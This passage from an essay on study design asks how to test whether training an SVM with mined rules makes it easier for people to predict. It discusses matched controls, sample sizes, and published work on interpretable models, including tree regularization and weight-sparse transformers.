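A partial remedy is to score the cases the SVM gets right separately from those it gets wrong. The participants above would match the SVM on 70% of the first group and 30% of the second. These figures average 50% whatever the SVM's accuracy, so a higher average suggests that people know something about the SVM itself. This isn't proof, because people and SVMs may find the same patients difficult and make the same mistakes.

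Two SVMs can also be equally accurate but differ in how often they predict each class. Of two SVMs with 70% accuracy, one might predict "positive" for 60% of patients and the other for 80%. Someone who always guesses "positive" would guess the first SVM's output correctly 60% of the time and the second's 80%. The mined rules seem to have pushed the blast-furnace SVM toward always predicting "proper", which alone could have made its output easier to guess.

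Researchers should match the two SVMs on both accuracy and the share of positive outputs. They could pick a pair with similar accuracy on validation records, then choose 40 test patients for whom each SVM is right 28 times and gives 24 positive outputs. This may mean using a less accurate version of one SVM, which is acceptable in a study of how well people understand it.

### Holding the predictions fixed

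*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) removed accuracy as a confound by giving different groups the same predictions. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its weights or saw it as a black box. For the ordinary apartments used in the main comparison, the rounded predictions were identical in all four conditions.

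The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. People who saw the two-feature model's weights were best at predicting its output, and the model's accuracy could not explain this. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box followed theirs, although doing so would have improved their estimates. In a later analysis, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output, so showing people a model's weights does not necessarily make it easier to simulate.

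Seeing the weights also made people worse at correcting a serious mistake by the model. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's price than people who saw a black box. A second experiment, with 750 participants and lower prices, gave the same result.

In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, except among people warned about the unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect the weights overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment. Their participants were laypeople, so doctors might behave differently, but a rule on the screen could distract a doctor too.

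An experiment on rules cannot copy this design exactly, because researchers can show or hide a weight without changing the model, but training with a rule is supposed to change the SVM. If the training left every output the same, it could not help people predict those outputs.

### Separating training from showing

A better design varies two things independently: whether training used the rule and whether participants see it. This gives four groups:

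| | Participants do not see the rule | Participants see the rule |
|---|---|---|
| SVM trained without the rule | A | B |
| SVM trained with the rule | C | D |

Researchers would assign people to the groups at random. Everyone would first study 20 practice patients with the outputs of their group's SVM, then predict its outputs for the 40 matched patients without feedback. Researchers should introduce the rule to groups B and D with the same wording, such as "this rule describes some of the computer's decisions".

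The difference between B and A measures how much people learn about an ordinary SVM from reading the rule. The difference between C and A tests whether training with the rule makes the SVM easier to predict for people who haven't been told the rule. The comparison between D and B matters most for Chen and colleagues' claim, because both groups know the rule, so a difference must come from how the SVM was trained.

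Suppose A and C score 60%, and B and D score 68%. Reading the rule then adds eight points with either SVM, and training with the rule adds none. A researcher who compared only D with A would wrongly report that the constrained SVM was eight points more interpretable. If D scored 75% instead, seven points would come from training with the rule. Reading the rule would then add 15 points for the constrained SVM and eight for the ordinary one.

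### Controls for the content of the rule

Even if D did better than B, the rule's content might not be the reason. A penalty on correctly labelled examples acts like extra weight, so researchers should also train an SVM that gives more weight to the same examples. If people who see the liver rule can predict this SVM as well as pTsm-SVM, using the rule's formula in training did not itself make the classifier more predictable.

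Random rules provide another control. Researchers can draw random lines in the plane of two features until one covers as many patients as the mined rule, then use it in training and show it on the screen. Participants may try harder simply because they have a rule to apply, and they would do this with a random rule too.

An inverted rule covers the same region as the original rule but assigns the opposite class. It is most useful when shown to participants, because training with it would probably reduce accuracy, as reversed constraints did for the dementia lists, and so leave the classifiers unmatched on accuracy. People who rely on an inverted rule should do worse on the patients it covers. If they don't, they are probably ignoring the rule, and any benefit from the correct version needs another explanation.

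Researchers should also test the rules as a classifier on their own. For the liver data, they could predict "negative" for the 14 men whom the negative rule covers and "positive" for everyone else. These predictions match the label for 214 of the 345 men, or 62%, compared with 58% for always predicting "positive". Researchers can then count how often the same predictions match the SVM's. Participants who match the SVM no more often than the rules do may have understood the rules, but they have shown no further knowledge of the SVM.

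### Patients inside and outside the rule's region

A rule with low coverage can have only a small effect on the overall score. Let c be the coverage, and let h₁ and h₀ be the shares of covered patients for whom the constrained and ordinary SVMs follow the rule. If participants always apply the rule where they can, and do equally well with both SVMs elsewhere, then

D − B = c(h₁ − h₀)

The two liver rules together cover 9.6% of the men. If pTsm-SVM agreed with them for 99% of covered men and the ordinary SVM for 90%, the difference would be nine percentage points among covered men but only 0.9 overall. Researchers should therefore score covered patients separately and include more of them than an ordinary sample would contain.

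Researchers can estimate h₁ and h₀ from new patients before recruiting anybody for the experiment. If the two are equal, people who apply the rule will do equally well with both SVMs in the region the rule covers, so there is little reason to run the experiment. The liver data are a poor choice in any case, because the rules cover only 33 men, most of whom were probably in the training set.

The score outside the region also matters, because a rule can mislead people about patients it does not cover. A doctor who learns that certain values imply "positive" may assume that all other values imply "negative". If the rule covers 10% of patients, a loss of about 2.2 points outside the region would cancel a gain of 20 points inside it.

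### Planting errors for people to find

People may want to understand an SVM to know when to overrule it. To test whether they can tell, researchers can change the labels of one type of patient in the training data, train both SVMs on the altered data, and check that both learned the same error. They would then ask doctors which outputs they would reject. Some of the outputs must be correct, since a doctor who rejects everything would catch every error.

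For mined rules, the researchers should change the labels before running the mining algorithm. The rules may then contain the error, and a doctor might notice that one makes no medical sense, whether or not an SVM was trained on it. Comparing D with B would again show whether the training mattered.

The test cases should also include errors outside the rules' regions, where a familiar rule may make doctors trust the SVM too much. Researchers need to measure this excess trust separately from forward simulation, because people in the apartment experiments who saw a model's two weights predicted its output better but corrected its worst mistake less.

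### Counting the rules needed to describe an SVM

Researchers can also use rule extraction to measure how simple an SVM is to describe, without recruiting anybody. A common method uses a decision tree:

1. Record the trained SVM's output for many inputs and ignore the true labels.
2. Train a decision tree to predict these outputs. Each path from the top of the tree to an endpoint is one rule.
3. Measure fidelity, the share of new inputs on which the tree and the SVM agree.
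4. Find the smallest tree that reaches a fixed fidelity, such as 95%, and count its endpoints.

If a decision tree needs 40 rules to reproduce the ordinary SVM's predictions and 15 to reproduce the constrained SVM's, the constrained SVM is easier to describe with rules. This comparison does not depend directly on accuracy, because the tree copies each SVM's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

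A biased classifier can look simple. If an SVM classifies 80% of patients as positive, the single rule "always positive" has a fidelity of 80%. Researchers should therefore require high fidelity within each class.

A fair test also requires an extraction method that can use linear rules. An ordinary decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so it can only approximate a slanted line like the liver rule with many small steps. Training an SVM to follow the liver rule perfectly could therefore increase the number of extracted rules.

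The number of extracted rules also depends on the extraction algorithm. *Detecting relevant variables and interactions in supervised classification* (Carrizosa, Martín-Barragán and Romero Morales, 2010) uses artificial data in which two features form a four-by-four chessboard and two others are irrelevant, so 16 rules describe the classes perfectly. A standard tree program trained on 1,000 examples used 62 splits, 13 of them on irrelevant features, and was right 90.2% of the time. Such programs pick one split at a time, and on a chessboard no single split separates the classes well. The number of extracted rules is therefore an upper limit on how many are needed to describe an SVM.

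### Comparing models at equal performance

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, used tree size as a training penalty for neural networks. During training, they repeatedly fitted a decision tree to the network's outputs and calculated the average number of yes-or-no questions the tree needed to classify a case. This number doesn't change smoothly with the network's weights, so they trained a second, smaller network to estimate it. Their penalty depends on how simply the whole model can be described, whereas pTsm-SVM's penalty depends on the model's scores at a few points.

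They plotted performance against this average path length, so a reader can compare networks that perform equally well or are equally simple. On an artificial task, networks with the tree penalty reached an AUC of about 0.9 with an average of 10 questions, while networks with ordinary weight penalties needed more than 25. On data from 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, the tree penalty raised the AUC by 0.05 to 0.1 among networks whose trees needed 2 to 10 questions.

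Across the tasks, the trees agreed with the networks on 81% to 93% of test cases. Wu and colleagues also consulted a sepsis specialist, who found the tree for predicting mechanical ventilation sensible. The tree for deaths in hospital made some strange predictions, such as high mortality for some young patients without organ failure. These predictions led to ideas about missing variables, but that tree agreed with the network on only 81% of test cases, so the network may not have made all of the same predictions. The specialist's comments are encouraging, but they are one person's opinion and don't test whether people can predict the networks.

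*Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019), a longer version, uses an artificial example to show why matching matters. A network without a penalty was 83.0% accurate and needed 17.9 questions on average. Penalising the most complex of five regions raised accuracy to 93.1% and cut the questions to 8.2. If people predicted the second network better, the reason could be its higher accuracy or its fewer questions. A cleaner comparison is between an ordinary weight penalty (85.5% accuracy, 16.1 questions) and a tree penalty over the whole input space (84.5% accuracy, 6.3 questions), because the simpler network was slightly less accurate.

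Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI made a similar comparison with transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping performance at a fixed level. The remaining connections form a "circuit".

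The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well, so better performance cannot explain the difference. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability. At a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse.

Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, and they spent about a day studying each of three circuits by hand. One circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text, so they expected it to fail on very long nested lists, and it did. This is good evidence that they understood the circuit, because knowing the right answer would not have helped them predict the mistake. Ordinary models of similar ability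 made the same mistake, so studying the constrained model also taught them something about unconstrained ones. But they were testing their own model, and no comparison group tried to predict failures by studying an ordinary model.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) adds controls like those an SVM study needs. A language model writes a short description of the text on which a particular weight matters. To pass, the description must account for at least 75% of the weight's effect, its negation must account for at most 25%, and the description must apply to no more than half of the text. In two sparse models, 15.0% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights reliably passed on ten new samples of text, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models.

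Far fewer weights passed on new text. In the ordinary model with the lowest result, 12.0% of weights passed on the text used to write the descriptions, 5.0% on one new sample, and 0.4% under the strict test with ten samples. The models with 9.6% and 1.5% have the same architecture, but they may not predict text equally well.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) compares circuits across five levels of sparsity and three random seeds, which set the starting point of training. An SVM study should likewise use several training samples, because a single pair of SVMs might differ by chance.

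### Carrington's measures for SVMs

Carrington (2018), in *Kernel Methods and Measures for Classification with Transparency, Interpretability and Accuracy*, proposes measures designed for SVMs. One rates the kernel on six yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it corresponds to a finite list of known features. A linear kernel meets five and scores 83%, while a Gaussian kernel meets two and scores 33%. Adding rules to training doesn't change the kernel, so pTsm-SVM and its baseline would both score 33%.

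A second measure counts support vectors. An SVM scores 1 if it has three, which Carrington takes as the minimum, and 0 if every training example is a support vector. With 241 liver records, an SVM with 25 support vectors would score about 0.91 and one with 200 about 0.17. Rules could affect this measure, but so can ν, the setting that determines the minimum number of support vectors, so a fair comparison must use the same ν for both SVMs.

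For the third measure, Carrington slightly raises and lowers each feature of each example and records how fast the score changes. He then calculates the entropy of these sensitivities, which is low when most of them are similar. An SVM that reacts the same way to every feature and every patient therefore gets the best rating. This measure could show whether a rule had made the score's sensitivity more uniform.

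Carrington tested the measures against his own expectations about SVMs, not against people's ability to understand the models. For example, he expected a higher penalty for training errors to reduce the number of support vectors, and it did in about 82% of comparisons. The best version of the sensitivity measure agreed with his expectations only 62% to 64% of the time, and two other versions did about as well as chance. An improvement on these measures would be a reason to run an experiment with people, but it couldn't replace one.

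He also objects to judging an explanation by whether its yes-or-no decisions match the model's. A tree can have perfect fidelity and still not show whether a patient's score is 0.01 or 3, so fidelity is not enough for a doctor who wants to know which decisions are close.

### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose one group predicts the SVM correctly 75% of the time and another 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

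n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.10² ≈ 325

independent judgements. If one person makes 40 judgements, they are not independent, because some people are better at the task than others. The required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per person and ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same person. With m = 40 and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 2.95, so each group needs about 960 judgements from 24 people.

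Having each person judge more patients cannot fully make up for having few people. With ρ = 0.05, each group needs at least 17 people, however many patients each one judges. Only two neurologists rated the dementia lists, and only six clinicians judged the boosted trees. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had about 250 people per condition in their first experiment and used a statistical model that accounts for repeated answers by the same person. An SVM study should also account for everyone judging the same patients.

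Testing whether the rule helps more with the constrained SVM than with the ordinary one requires about twice as many judgements per group as comparing two groups, because it combines the uncertainty of four groups. The low coverage of the liver rules would be an even bigger problem, because detecting the overall difference of 0.9 percentage points would take more than 45,000 independent judgements per group. Detecting the difference between 99% and 90% inside the region the rules cover would take only about 100.

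### Results that would count against the claim

Before collecting data, researchers should decide which outcome matters most and how large a gain would be useful. If they choose forward simulation inside the rule's region and a gain of at least five points, the following results would count against the claim that training with the rule makes an SVM more interpretable:

- People who see the rule predict the constrained SVM less than five points better than the ordinary one, and the confidence interval excludes a larger gain.
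- They do just as well when the SVM was trained with a random rule, or with extra weight on the same examples.
- The gain disappears when the two SVMs have the same accuracy and the same share of positive outputs.
- A loss outside the region cancels the gain inside it.

If people predict the constrained SVM's outputs better but miss more planted errors, the researchers should report both results rather than combining them into one interpretability score. The results would then support the claim that the constraints help people predict the classifier, but not that they help people catch its mistakes.

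A difference that is not statistically significant would not rule out a useful gain. With 325 independent judgements per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about seven points either side of the measured difference, so even a measured difference of zero would be compatible with a gain of up to about seven points. Narrowing the interval to three points either side would take about 1,770 judgements per group.
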